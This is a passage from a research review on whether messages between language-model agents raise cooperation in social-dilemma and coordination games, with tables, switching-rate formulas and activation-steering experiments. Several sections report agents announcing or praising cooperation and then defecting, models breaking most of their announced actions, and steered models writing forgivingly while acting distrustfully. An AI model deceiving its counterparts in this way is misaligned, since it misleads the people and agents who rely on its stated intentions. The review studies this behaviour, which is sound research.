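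| Model | Standard payoffs | Flipped payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, answering directly | 0% | 70% |
| GPT-4o, reasoning first | 0% | 35% |
| Mistral-Nemo, answering directly | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-Nemo, reasoning first | 10% | 15% |

GPT-4o responded to the change, but only half as often when it reasoned first. This may be because its written reasoning identified the game as the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, which it hadn't been told, and then got part of the table wrong by assuming the textbook version, in which a lone defector goes free and the cooperator gets the longest sentence. Mistral-Nemo hardly responded to the change. Newer models may read the table more accurately, but a model can evidently recognise the game even when its name is left out.

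A model that recognizes the prisoner's dilemma could distort an experiment on talk by repeating what it learned in training, whether that favors cooperation or defection. If it follows the rule "start by cooperating, then copy your partner", it may cooperate so often without messages that adding them can't raise the rate. Another model may repeat that promises are worthless in a one-shot dilemma, regardless of the message it receives.

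### Comparing play with and without talk

Adding a message stage also makes the prompt longer and introduces words such as "communicate" and "partner". If cooperation then rises, the new wording may be the cause. Both conditions should therefore use the same prompt, including the description of the message stage, and differ only in the message the model receives. The condition without communication could use a blank message, but silence after an invitation to talk may seem unfriendly. An irrelevant message, like the conversations about incomes in Dawes's experiment, is a useful second control.

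Renaming the actions deals with a different problem. If an action is called "cooperate", a message containing that word may make the model more likely to repeat it. Random letters, as in Affonso's design, weaken this link. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* used "Option A" and "Option B" and kept moral language out of the prompt, but defection was always "Option A", so a preference for A would have looked like selfishness.

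Researchers also need to test several framings, each with and without messages. Talk could raise Grok's cooperation rate by at most 73 percentage points at the payoff scale where it cooperated least without messages, but by at most 9 points where it cooperated most. Averaging across models before comparing play with and without messages would hide these limits, as it hid the effect of payoff size.

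The same precaution applies to the test suggested earlier for a fixed dislike of breaking promises, which was to multiply the payoffs and see whether agents stop keeping their word. Suppose a model cooperates 40% of the time in silence and 70% with talk, and that these rates fall to 20% and 50% when the payoffs are ten times higher. Talk adds 30 points in both cases, so the 20-point drop in cooperation with talk comes from the lower baseline and doesn't show that promises have less effect at higher stakes.

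Finally, a study should include payoff changes that ought to affect behavior. A model that responds to incentives should cooperate in Harmony, where cooperation always earns more, and a model that doesn't respond to them is a poor subject for testing whether talk can overcome the temptation to defect. In the repeated game, a study can vary the continuation probability for the same purpose. Tewolde and colleagues found that changing it between 0.7 and 0.9 made little difference to cooperation between fixed partners, but with their payoffs the grim strategy can sustain cooperation once the probability reaches (3 − 2)/(3 − 1) = 0.5, so all their values were high enough. Running the game at 0.3 as well would be more informative. Selfish players can't sustain cooperation at that probability, so if talk helped as much there as at 0.8, the reason couldn't be agreement on a strategy that punishes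 defection.

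## Does talk raise cooperation between language models?

Talk raises cooperation between people so often that researchers mainly debate why. Its effect on language models has not been consistent. When researchers ran the same game with and without messages, some models cooperated more with messages, others cooperated less, and one cooperated more or less depending on the language of the prompt.

### English, Arabic and Vietnamese

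Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick play the Prisoner's Dilemma, each against a copy of itself. Games lasted one round or ten, and only some of the agents were told how many. The researchers wrote the prompts in three languages. They told each agent that it was either cooperative or selfish, but not which personality its partner had. In half the games, each agent sent a message before every choice. The researchers ran each setting ten times.

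The payoffs were penalties. In the standard version, both players got 2 for mutual cooperation and 6 for mutual defection, while a lone defector got 0 and a lone cooperator 10. Messages changed the penalties as follows:

| Model | Arabic | English | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | Lower | Lower in most settings, and by more | Higher |
| GPT-4o | Slightly higher | Slightly higher | Slightly higher |

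Llama's penalties were lower in Vietnamese than in the other two languages, even with messages. It therefore had less room to improve there, but that doesn't explain why messages made its results worse.

Buscemi and colleagues conclude that communication fosters cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Their results support this for Llama in two languages, but not for GPT-4o. The total penalty is also an imperfect measure of cooperation. In a harsher version of the game, the total was 10 whether both players cooperated, receiving 5 each, or one exploited the other.

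Pairs that included an agent assigned a selfish personality also generally got higher penalties, especially when they exchanged messages in English or Vietnamese. In Arabic, penalties varied little between pairings.

Over ten rounds without messages, Llama tended to defect more after the first round, but with messages it cooperated more steadily. Lorè and colleagues also found steadier play after messages. GPT-4o gradually defected more with or without messages. Longer messages were not reliably associated with better results. In the repeated game, Llama wrote its longest messages, averaging over 700 characters, in Vietnamese, the language in which talk raised its penalties.

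### Sentences against numbers

Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026), in *When Numbers Start Talking*, ran a larger comparison that also tested whether the content of a message matters. They used GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Mistral Large and DeepSeek-V3. Each model played itself in the Prisoner's Dilemma, Snowdrift, Stag Hunt and Harmony, again with agents described as cooperative or selfish. For every combination of game, model and personalities, the researchers ran 50 single-round games and 20 games of ten rounds under each of these conditions:

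- silence;
- free messages in English;
- messages consisting of ten numbers;
- ten random numbers that the agent produced on request, without being told that they were a message;
- ten random numbers from a computer program, which the agents saw as if they had exchanged them.

The conditions with numbers came in decimal and hexadecimal versions, making eight conditions in all. The computer's numbers are a useful control because they add text to the prompt without giving an agent any information about its partner.

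The table gives cooperation rates for single-round games:

| Model and game | Personalities | Free messages | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Prisoner's Dilemma | Both selfish | 14% | 0% in silence |
| GPT-4o, Stag Hunt | One of each | 35% | 52% in silence |
| DeepSeek-V3, Prisoner's Dilemma | Both selfish | 33% | 74% across the other seven conditions |
| DeepSeek-V3, Stag Hunt | One of each | 37% | 88% across the other seven conditions |
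| Claude Haiku 4.5, Prisoner's Dilemma | Both selfish | 2% | 53% with decimal messages |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Stag Hunt | Both selfish | 4% | 59% with decimal messages |

Cooperation was lower with free messages in five of the six rows, but only the GPT-4o rows compare free messages with silence alone. The researchers chose these comparisons to support patterns they wanted to highlight, so the table doesn't show how common such drops are. The increase for selfish GPT-4o agents is statistically solid but small, at 14 cooperative choices out of 100.

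With free messages, pairs of cooperative agents cooperated at least 98% of the time in every model and game. Most of these pairs cooperated nearly as often without messages, so talk could not have raised their cooperation rate by much.

Talk can help agents even when it lowers cooperation. In one exchange between GPT-4o agents playing the Prisoner's Dilemma, the cooperative agent proposed that both cooperate. The selfish agent replied that both should defect, then defected. If a selfish agent is equally frank in the Stag Hunt, its partner does better by defecting too. With the payoffs used here, a lone stag hunter gets 0 and the partner gets 3, whereas two defectors get 2 each. An honest warning would then lower the cooperation rate but raise the pair's total from 3 to 4. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting in response to the warning protects the cooperative agent but raises the total penalty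 from 5 to 6.

Another possible explanation is the wording of the prompt. Agents asked for a message were told to stay in character, treat the scenario as real and be convincing. Agents that played in silence got no such instructions, so selfish agents that sent messages may have acted more selfishly because they had just been asked to write in that role. The instruction to stay in character can't be the whole explanation, because agents sending numbers received it too, and selfish DeepSeek agents still cooperated more than 54% of the time with numbers in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Writing a persuasive argument as a selfish character may have more effect than the instruction alone.

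Labels strongly influenced how Mistral Large played. In single-round games, agents labelled "cooperative" nearly always cooperated and agents labelled "selfish" nearly always defected, whatever the game. The selfish agents defected even in Harmony, so they were evidently following the word "selfish" rather than their payoffs.

### What repetition changed

For the ten-round games, Buscemi and colleagues report choices in the last round. The agents knew the number of rounds, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma they were also told in the prompt that only the last round's penalty would count. The first nine choices therefore carried no penalty and worked much like additional cheap talk. In theory, selfish agents should all defect in the last round.

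The agents often cooperated, but the effect of language again depended on the model. In GPT-4o pairs with one agent of each personality, the cooperation rate was 53% with free messages and 19% with numbers. Selfish DeepSeek agents cooperated less with free messages (18%) than with numbers (96%).

Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated more with any kind of message than in silence, but computer-generated random numbers tended to raise its cooperation more than meaningful messages did, particularly when one of the agents was selfish. If the experiment had compared only silence and free messages, researchers would have attributed the increase to talk, although meaningless text can also produce it.

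The first version of the paper, which Buscemi and colleagues released in January 2026, reported results only for GPT-4o. In those results, natural language generally looked like the best channel for cooperation in repeated games. The October 2026 revision added the other three models, and DeepSeek's results contradicted that impression. The revision also corrected the payoffs for Snowdrift, because the January version had listed those of a Prisoner's Dilemma instead.

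### What the numbers conveyed

When Buscemi and colleagues asked agents to communicate in numbers, the agents mostly repeated payoffs. In the single-round Prisoner's Dilemma, 82% of the decimal numbers GPT-4o sent were either 1, the penalty for mutual cooperation, or 0, the penalty for successfully exploiting a partner. GPT-4o's hexadecimal messages were much more varied and had no obvious connection to the payoffs.

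To find out whether receivers reacted to what the numbers were, the researchers tested whether an agent's choice depended on the most frequent number it had received. They ran a separate test for each combination of model, game, personalities and number format, leaving out combinations with too little variation. For single-round games, the results were:

| Source of the numbers | Tests showing a significant link |
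|---|---|
| Agent, sent as a message | 21 of 60 |
| Agent, produced as random numbers | 23 of 57 |
| Computer program | 0 of 53 |

Chance would produce about three significant results in each row. Receivers therefore responded to numbers from another agent, whether or not that agent meant to communicate. The content of the computer's numbers had no detectable effect, but their presence could still change behaviour. Cooperative Mistral agents in the single-round Prisoner's Dilemma cooperated 59% of the time after seeing the computer's numbers, compared with 95% across the other six conditions, which included silence and free messages.

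The agents did not develop a reliable code for promising cooperation. In 18 of the 50 Stag Hunt games between a cooperative and a selfish GPT-4o agent, the cooperative agent sent a row of 4s, the payoff for hunting stag together, and received a row of 3s. It then cooperated in nine of these games and defected in the other nine. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, one cooperative agent sent the first ten Fibonacci numbers, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. The selfish partner continued the sequence correctly and then defected.

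### One word before a stag hunt

*Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025) found a much larger positive effect of talk, but its main game was a four-player Stag Hunt. If all four hunt stag, each gets 10 points. If anyone hunts hare instead, the hare hunters get 3 each and the stag hunters get nothing.

An agent that cares only about points should hunt stag if it thinks there is at least a 30% chance that all three others will. If the others decide independently, this requires each of them to hunt stag with a probability of about 67%. All four agents want the same outcome and need only be confident enough to try for it, so in theory a message has a good chance of helping.

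The players were four open-weight models: Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3. They played three rounds, and in one condition each agent broadcast a single word before choosing. Without messages, groups of four different models never hunted stag. With messages, the models soon settled on the word "stag", which made up 73% of messages in cooperative rounds. Words such as "together" and "cooperate" worked less well, perhaps because they didn't name an action.

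Different versions of the paper give different figures for how much the messages helped. The abstract that Madmoun and Lahlou published in conference proceedings in March 2026 reports that cooperation rose from 0% to 48.3%. A revised preprint reports a rise from 0% to 96.7%. The lower figure is almost exactly half the higher one, and results from another set of groups may explain why.

Those groups consisted of two pairs, each from the same model family. With messages, their agents earned an average of 30.0 points over three rounds, with no variation. That is the maximum, which requires all four agents to hunt stag every time. Yet the version with the lower figures gives these groups a cooperation rate of 50.0%, slightly less than their 52.2% without messages. Counting every message as an additional choice other than "stag" would halve the rates with messages, so the higher figure of 96.7%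 is probably the correct one.

The prompts for the two conditions also differed in ways that may have affected the result. Agents asked to send a word were told it was meant to help them coordinate with the others. They were also told to consider, before choosing, whether the words they had received signalled cooperation or a trick. The prompt without messages included neither instruction, and it specified ten rounds, while the prompts with messages gave no number. No condition used irrelevant words, so some of the gain may have come from telling the agents to think about coordination.

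### A public pool with and without a dilemma

Madmoun and Lahlou also tested talk in a four-player public goods game, which is closer to the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent received 20 tokens a round and could put any number of them into a shared pool. After seeing the contributions, an agent could punish another by spending one token to remove three of theirs.

| Pool multiplied by | Contributed without talk | Contributed with talk | Average payoff without talk | Average payoff with talk |
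|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 48% | 71% | 184.4 | 127.5 |
| 4.0 | 55% | 100% | 457.9 | 480.0 |

With a multiplier of 1.6, a contributed token returns only 0.40 to its owner, who therefore has an incentive to keep it. The increase from 48% to 71% is evidence that talk can help in a social dilemma, although the threat of punishment also gives selfish agents a reason to contribute.

With a multiplier of 4, an agent gets back every token it contributes, and each of the other three agents gains a token too. An agent loses nothing by contributing, so the game is no longer a social dilemma. Madmoun and Lahlou also ran this version with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o1-preview, and contributions rose from 0% without messages to 100% with them. This shows that, without messages, these models failed to contribute even when they had nothing to lose, but Madmoun and Lahlou take it as evidence that even advanced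 models need communication in social dilemmas.

The payoffs reported with talk don't fit the stated length of ten rounds. If everyone contributes everything and the multiplier is 4, each agent earns 80 tokens a round, or 800 over ten rounds, but the reported payoff is 480, exactly what an agent would earn in six. So the lower average payoffs with talk at the lower multiplier may not mean that talk made the agents poorer. Agents there contributed more with talk, and Madmoun and Lahlou attribute the lower payoffs to exploitation and punishment of agents who signalled cooperation.

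If the games with talk lasted six rounds at both multipliers, the apparent loss at 1.6 is actually a gain, with the average payoff per round rising from 18.4 tokens without talk to about 21.3 with it. Differences in game length affect the contribution rates less than the totals, but they could still matter if agents contribute less in later rounds.

### Delayed reactions

Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata (2026), in *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays*, studied a different kind of communication. They delayed the moment when an agent's change of action took effect and became visible to its partner. The agents had no channel for sending messages.

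Pairs of agents running on GPT-5-mini or Claude Sonnet 4 played a continuous Prisoner's Dilemma for 60 seconds, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The agents could change their action every second and knew about the delay. The researchers gave them all the same personality (very agreeable, anxious and not very conscientious) and told them to maximise their own reward. They ran ten trials for each length of delay.

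During the last 20 seconds, mutual cooperation was most common when there was no delay. It fell at delays of 5 and 10 seconds, then partly recovered at 15 and 20 seconds. Mutual defection hardly changed, so the fall came mainly from one agent exploiting the other more often.

A delay makes exploitation more profitable because the partner can't respond immediately. With a 5-second delay, a defector earns 5 points instead of 3 for at least 5 seconds before retaliation takes effect. One agent wrote that its partner's failure to retaliate showed patience and a willingness to keep cooperating, and then defected.

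Nishimoto and colleagues attribute the later recovery to the slower pace of retaliation. At moderate delays, the agents exploited each other in turn, but long delays left too little time for many such exchanges. A simple simulation supports this explanation by producing a similar fall and recovery. Its agents usually copied their partner's last action and otherwise defected with a probability that rose with the delay.

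The design may also have contributed to the recovery. With a 20-second delay, any change an agent makes in the last 20 seconds of the game comes too late to take effect. The agents also saw only the most recent 15 seconds of changes, so at the longest delay, an agent would see its partner's retaliation after its own defection had disappeared from the record. It might not recognise the retaliation as a response to its defection, which could also interrupt a series of reprisals.

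### Does talk help outside coordination games?

The first six rows of the table below cover social dilemmas, and the next three cover coordination games. In the last row, contributing costs nothing.

| Source | Game | Models | Effect of talk on cooperation or coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buscemi and colleagues, 2025 | Prisoner's Dilemma, one or ten rounds | Llama 4 Maverick | Up in Arabic and mostly in English, down in Vietnamese |
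| Buscemi and colleagues, 2025 | Prisoner's Dilemma, one or ten rounds | GPT-4o | Slightly down |
| Buscemi and colleagues, 2026 | Prisoner's Dilemma, one round, selfish pairs | GPT-4o | Up from 0% to 14% |
| Buscemi and colleagues, 2026 | Prisoner's Dilemma, one round, selfish pairs | DeepSeek-V3 | Down: 33%, against 74% in the other conditions |
| Buscemi and colleagues, 2026 | Prisoner's Dilemma, last of ten rounds | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Up, but also up with random numbers |
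| Madmoun and Lahlou | Public goods with punishment, multiplier 1.6 | Four open models | Up from 48% to 71% |
| Madmoun and Lahlou | Stag Hunt, four players | Four open models | Up from 0%, probably to 96.7% |
| Buscemi and colleagues, 2026 | Stag Hunt, one round, one agent of each personality | GPT-4o, Mistral Large, DeepSeek-V3 | Down |
| Buscemi and colleagues, 2025 | Battle of the Sexes, ten rounds | GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick | Mostly worse coordination |
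| Madmoun and Lahlou | Public goods with punishment, multiplier 4 | Four open models | Up from 55% to 100% |

In the social dilemmas, talk raised cooperation in some models and settings and lowered it in others, so the results don't support a general rule that talk helps. The strongest increase was in the public goods game, where agents met repeatedly and could punish each other. That result can't show whether talk would also overcome the temptation to defect in a single round without punishment.

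The coordination games don't support the rule either. In the Battle of the Sexes, the players want to match but prefer different options. Over ten rounds without messages, GPT-4o went from almost never matching its partner to matching it a moderate share of the time. With messages, it improved only slightly. Llama improved a little without messages and got slightly worse with them, although in Vietnamese it earned at least as much with messages as without. The estimates were imprecise, but these results still fit poorly with the view that models need only a way to communicate in order to coordinate.

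The players' interests may explain why the two Stag Hunt experiments had different results. Madmoun and Lahlou told all four agents to maximise their own scores, which all of them could do by hunting stag together. Buscemi and colleagues told one agent in each pair in the table that it was selfish, and GPT-4o and Mistral may have treated that as an instruction to defect even where cooperation could earn a higher score. In the Battle of the Sexes, the payoffs gave the agents a reason to disagree. Talk seems to have helped most when the agents already favoured the same outcome and only needed assurance that the others would try for it.

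Very few studies have tested free messages in a true one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, and none appears to have used a frontier model released in 2026. The newest models in the comparisons above date from late 2025, and all the agents that played the one-shot game had assigned personalities. Newer models, or agents without assigned personalities, might react differently.

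## How a message changes a model's choice

The comparisons in the last section show that agents with a message channel may behave differently, but they rarely show why. A message's content, its sender, the history before it, or the length it adds to the prompt might change the choice. Some researchers have therefore varied these one at a time or altered the model's internal state as it chooses. Lorè and colleagues have done the most detailed work of this kind. They mainly asked whether messages make agents repeat their choices from round to round, which agents can do without cooperating.

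### Less switching

Lorè and colleagues tested four small open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each played the Prisoner's Dilemma, Snowdrift, Stag Hunt and Harmony against a copy of itself. The prompt presented the game in one of six ways: neutrally, or as a matter of business, environmental policy, friendship, teamwork or international relations. For each combination of model, game and framing, they ran 100 pairs of agents with messages and 100 without, for a total of 19,200 pairs.

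For an agent that plays ten rounds, the switching rate is

**S = (1/9) × Σ 1[aₜ ≠ aₜ₋₁], summed over rounds 2 to 10.**

Here aₜ is the action in round t, and the bracket equals 1 if the agent changed its action and 0 if it didn't. An agent that cooperates for four rounds and then defects for six has a rate of 1/9, or 11%.

On average, the rate was 63.8% without messages and 18.9% with them. Of the 96 combinations of model, game and framing, 71 were significantly steadier with messages, five were less steady and 20 showed no clear change. The models differed a great deal:

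| Model | Switching without messages | Switching with messages | Steadier (of 24) | Less steady (of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 94% | 11% | 24 | 0 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 92% | 18% | 24 | 0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 32% | 17% | 13 | 3 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 37% | 29% | 10 | 2 |

All five reversals came from the friendship or teamwork framing, not the Prisoner's Dilemma. Qwen and Granite account for most of the average fall. The rate for Gemma and Falcon together fell only from about 34% to 23%.

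### Agents that alternate

Random choice can't produce switching rates as high as those of Qwen and Granite. An agent that cooperates at random with a fixed probability p has an expected switching rate of 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half, reached when p = 1/2. A single short game might exceed that by luck, but an average over hundreds of games won't.

If an agent cooperates at rate p and the correlation between one action and the next is ρ, its switching rate is S = 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ). A rate above 2p(1 − p) means that the agent tends to do the opposite of what it did last time. In Harmony without messages, Qwen cooperated in 50.1% of its choices and switched 99.8% of the time, so ρ was almost −1.

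Without messages, 91.5% of Qwen agents and 83.2% of Granite agents alternated between cooperating and defecting throughout. They did so even in Harmony, where cooperating always earns more. In 591 of the 600 Qwen pairs in that game, both agents alternated throughout, and in 434 of those pairs they cooperated together in one round and defected together in the next. Each agent in those 434 pairs averaged 2.5 points a round, instead of the 5 it would have earned if both had always cooperated.

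Reciprocity doesn't explain this. Two tit-for-tat players who open with the same action never change it. If they open with different actions, they swap actions every round, so their choices never match. Lorè and colleagues suggest that the models may tend to avoid repeating the last letter they wrote, but did not test this by presenting past rounds differently. If so, the baseline is unstable partly because of the format, and messages may help by putting other text between one letter and the next.

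*Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (Lorè and Heydari, 2026), an earlier study of the Prisoner's Dilemma, suggests that sampling noise is not the cause. Language models normally choose each word with some randomness, but the researchers turned that off. Without messages, average cooperation still swung widely between rounds for Qwen in five of the six framings and for Granite in all six. Messages removed most or all of the swings. Falcon and Gemma were perfectly steady without messages, but in the friendship framing they became less steady with them, Falcon much more than Gemma.

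That study measured how far a group's average cooperation rate deviated from a smooth curve. The measure misses alternation if half the agents cooperate in odd rounds and the other half in even rounds, because the average then stays at 50%. The switching rate detects this alternation because it tracks individual agents.

Larger models may have much less instability for messages to remove. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, had models play 50 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma without messages. When asked for an action without reasoning first, Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B cooperated with copies of themselves in every round, so their switching rate was already zero. Larger models can still become steadier with messages, as Llama 4 Maverick did in the experiment by Buscemi and colleagues.

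### What the agents settled on

An agent can stop switching by always cooperating or by always defecting. In this experiment, agents with messages mostly settled on cooperation, and their payoffs rose:

| Game | Both cooperate, without messages | Both cooperate, with messages | Points per round, without messages | Points per round, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 42% | 72% | 2.34 | 2.74 |
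| Snowdrift | 48% | 75% | 2.25 | 2.81 |
| Stag Hunt | 56% | 83% | 3.38 | 4.37 |
| Harmony | 58% | 83% | 3.40 | 4.43 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the cooperation rate rose from 44% to 91% for Qwen and from 48% to 76% for Granite. It also rose by about 10 percentage points for Gemma and Falcon, which had alternated far less. The benefit was more uniform than in the studies in the last section.

I still hesitate to count it as strong evidence that talk overcomes the temptation to defect. Cooperation was always option A, and A always came first, so the results would look much the same if messages simply made the models more likely to pick the first option. The share of A choices rose by 18 to 23 percentage points in all four games, although the games reward very different behaviour. Lorè and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with the labels or their order reversed. Their instructions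 also differed between conditions, because only agents with messages read that they should judge messages critically and that both sides would use them to raise their scores.

A low switching rate doesn't mean that an agent's strategy is good, either. An agent that keeps cooperating with a constant defector has a switching rate of 0 and earns nothing in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A tit-for-tat player with an erratic partner has good reason to switch often.

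Steadiness isn't the same as honesty either, since an agent that writes about trust before every round and defects every time also has a rate of 0. This experiment can't measure honesty because it bans agents from disclosing their actions.

### Replacing the message

When agents talk in every round, it is hard to isolate the effect of any one message, because each message affects the actions that follow and those actions affect later messages. Buscemi and colleagues faced this problem when they extended their test of number messages to ten-round games. Receivers' choices were linked to the numbers in 29 of 69 tests when agents sent the numbers, and in 3 of 61 when a computer program supplied them. But earlier rounds could have influenced both an agent's numbers and its partner's choice.

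Lorè and colleagues avoided this by replaying recorded games. They took 38,400 decisions from games with messages, kept the earlier conversation as it was and changed only the latest message. Then they read off the probability that the model gave to each action. If an agent cooperates with probability p in one round and q in the next, the chance that two independent draws differ is

**p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = (q − p)² + [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)].**

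The first term on the right is *drift*, the change in the agent's preference between rounds. The rest is *uncertainty*, the indecision within each round. Suppose an agent cooperates with probability 0.9 in round 1 and 0.6 in round 2. The chance of a switch is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.42. Drift contributes (0.6 − 0.9)² = 0.09, and uncertainty contributes 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.33. Other pairs of probabilities give very different mixtures:

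| Round 1 | Round 2 | Drift | Uncertainty | Expected switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The last row resembles Qwen's alternation, in which the agent is fairly sure of its choice each time but keeps reversing it.

The replacement text was four plain facts, such as that the sky is blue. The next table shows the reduction in expected switching for each version, in percentage points, compared with deleting the latest message. A negative number means more switching.

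| Text before the choice | Qwen | Falcon | Gemma | Granite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's real message | 12.9 | 4.4 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Agent's own message, presented as the partner's | 13.1 | 5.4 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| Partner's message, presented as the agent's own | 4.4 | 1.3 | −0.5 | −2.1 |
| Plain facts, presented as unrelated text | 7.4 | 4.8 | −0.6 | 2.4 |
| Plain facts, presented as the partner's message | −8.2 | −0.5 | −6.4 | −10.9 |

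Qwen responded to both the content of a message and its supposed sender. The partner's words steadied Qwen's choices much less when the prompt presented them as Qwen's own. But even unrelated facts had more than half the effect of a real message. They worked almost entirely by reducing uncertainty, while the real message also reduced drift, by 4.2 points. For Falcon, unrelated facts worked about as well as a real message.

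Presenting the irrelevant facts as the partner's message made all four models less steady. Granite was 10.2 points steadier with a real message than with an irrelevant one, but a real message had no effect compared with no message. The whole difference came from the irrelevant message disrupting the model. An experiment that used only irrelevant messages as its control would have credited the real message with a benefit it didn't have.

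The latest message also can't account for most of the fall in switching over whole games, which was 83 points for Qwen and 73.5 for Granite. The replay left all earlier messages in the conversation, so they may already have reduced switching. An agent's own messages might also have anchored its later choices.

Shortening the messages had mixed effects. In the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, Lorè and Heydari found that one-word messages made average cooperation steadier in 13 of 24 combinations of model and framing, while short sentences did so in 17. One-word messages did not help Falcon. The researchers also placed 50 agents in networks where each agent sent one message to all its neighbours. In these networks, one-word messages made Gemma less steady in two of three network types and Qwen less steady in one, but made Falcon steadier in two. The effects were small, and each condition had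 only ten networks. One-word messages worked well in Madmoun and Lahlou's stag hunt, but the agents there could name an option that everyone wanted.

### The same words after a different action

A promise from someone who has just cooperated is easier to believe than one from someone who has just defected. Lorè and colleagues tested whether the partner's last action changes how a model responds to a message. They combined both possible actions with the two standard messages described in the first section, one about mutual benefit and the other about the sender's own score. This table shows how much more switching they expected after the self-serving message than after the generous one, in percentage points:

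| Model | Partner had chosen A | Partner had chosen B |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | +3.2 | −3.6 |
| Falcon | +39.8 | −0.8 |
| Gemma | +11.9 | −24.3 |
| Granite | +19.9 | −12.7 |

After a cooperative move (A), a self-serving message made every model less steady. After a defection (B), it made three of them steadier than a generous message did, while the choice of message made little difference to Falcon. One possible reading is that models are steadier when the partner's message matches its move. Lorè and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, because A and B have different consequences in each game. The pattern holds in the Prisoner's Dilemma, although it is weak for Qwen.

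The table again measures switching, so it doesn't show whether agents believed the messages. A model that switches less when a defector writes selfishly may be settling on defection, which would be sensible. Averaging over the partner's actions would also have hidden much of the effect. For Gemma, a gain of 11.9 points and a loss of 24.3 would have averaged to a loss of 6.2.

### Changing the model's internal state

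A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, its current state is a long list of numbers, called an activation. Researchers can alter these numbers while the model runs and see whether its choices change.

Lorè and colleagues did this with Qwen and Falcon in the Prisoner's Dilemma. At every second layer, they averaged the activations after the generous message and after the self-serving one. The difference between the averages gave them a direction, d, which they scaled to length 1. Then they let agents play new games with messages. At every choice of action, they replaced the activation h with

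**h′ = h − (h · d)d,**

which removes the part of h that lies along d. If h were (3, 4) and d were (1, 0), for example, the result would be (0, 4). They left the writing of messages alone.

Removing the direction at layers 20, 22 and 24, out of 28, significantly increased switching in both models, but removing it at layers 2 to 18 did not do so in either. Qwen's switching rate rose from 6% to 70% at layer 22, and Falcon's rose by 58 percentage points at layer 20. After the change, Qwen's average uncertainty was about that of an agent that gives one action a probability of 97%, so it was alternating confidently, much as it had without messages, rather than choosing at random.

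The direction may simply represent a preference for A over B, because the generous and self-serving messages also favour different actions. Removing it could then disrupt play even if no message had been sent, so the disruption doesn't establish that the researchers removed the effect of the message. Lorè and colleagues also did not remove random directions for comparison, so they can't rule out that removing something else from the same layers would have had a similar effect.

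Lekeas and Stamatopoulos tested a direction of this kind more thoroughly, though without messages. In Llama-3-8B, they set the activation's component along one direction at layer 22 to increasingly high values, and the probability of cooperating rose steadily from 0 to 0.925. They then rebuilt the direction from three new sets of prompts. The new directions were almost identical to one another but nearly at right angles to the original, and the probability of cooperating was at most 0.51 when they set the component along a new direction to the highest value. Comparing average activations therefore doesn't reliably find the direction that controls a choice.

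They also found that the words "Cooperate" and "Defect" mattered more than the payoffs. When they renamed the actions "Circle" and "Square", the three larger models that had always cooperated now cooperated only 36% to 52% of the time. A strong leaning towards cooperation in the late layers of Llama-3-8B also disappeared. Lorè and colleagues avoided this problem in the action labels by using A and B, but a free message can still contain the word "cooperate". An agent might respond to that word as a cue without treating it as a promise.

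*Persona Vectors in Games* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) shows that an intervention can also change what a model writes without changing its choice in the same way. Sun and Zhang used Qwen 2.5-7B, as Lorè and colleagues did, and built a direction for altruism from the model's answers to moral dilemmas. Adding this direction at layer 20 made the model cooperate more often in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. It also raised the model's average gift from $15 to as much as $55 when the model had $100 to share with another player.

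In a game where the other player had betrayed the model's trust, a stronger push along a direction for forgiveness made the model's explanations sound more forgiving, as rated by another language model. But the model entrusted less money to that player, even while writing about cautiously rebuilding confidence. Changing an agent's internal state to make its messages friendlier may therefore not make its actions friendlier.

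Sun and Zhang also built separate directions for how altruistic or forgiving the model expects others to be. These changed its predictions about the other player more than the directions for its own behaviour did. This is relevant to promises because He and colleagues attributed most of the effect of talk between people to changed expectations about the partner. Sun and Zhang's agents received no messages, but their method could test whether a promise mainly changes what a model expects its partner to do or its own willingness to cooperate.

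## Repeated games, mixed groups and planted liars

In theory, agents that meet repeatedly can have a reason to keep their promises, because their partners can later punish them for breaking one. Researchers have tested this idea with small groups of language-model agents. Some groups mixed different models or included a program written to lie.

Shi and colleagues ran one of these repeated-game tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, and had the agents write their own announcements. The test extends the one-shot experiments in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), where nine models broke 56.6% of the announcements that the researchers had assigned to them.

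### Plans, announcements and actions

In each series, five agents played ten rounds of one of six games. The researchers ran 20 series under each of 126 conditions. In 18 conditions, all five agents ran on the same model. In the other 108, one or two ran on a different model from the rest.

In each round, as described in the first section, the agents planned privately, made public announcements in turn and then chose their actions privately. Afterwards they saw everyone's announcements, actions and payoffs.

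Three of the games were the Diner's Dilemma, the public goods game and the fishing game described in the first section. The others were:

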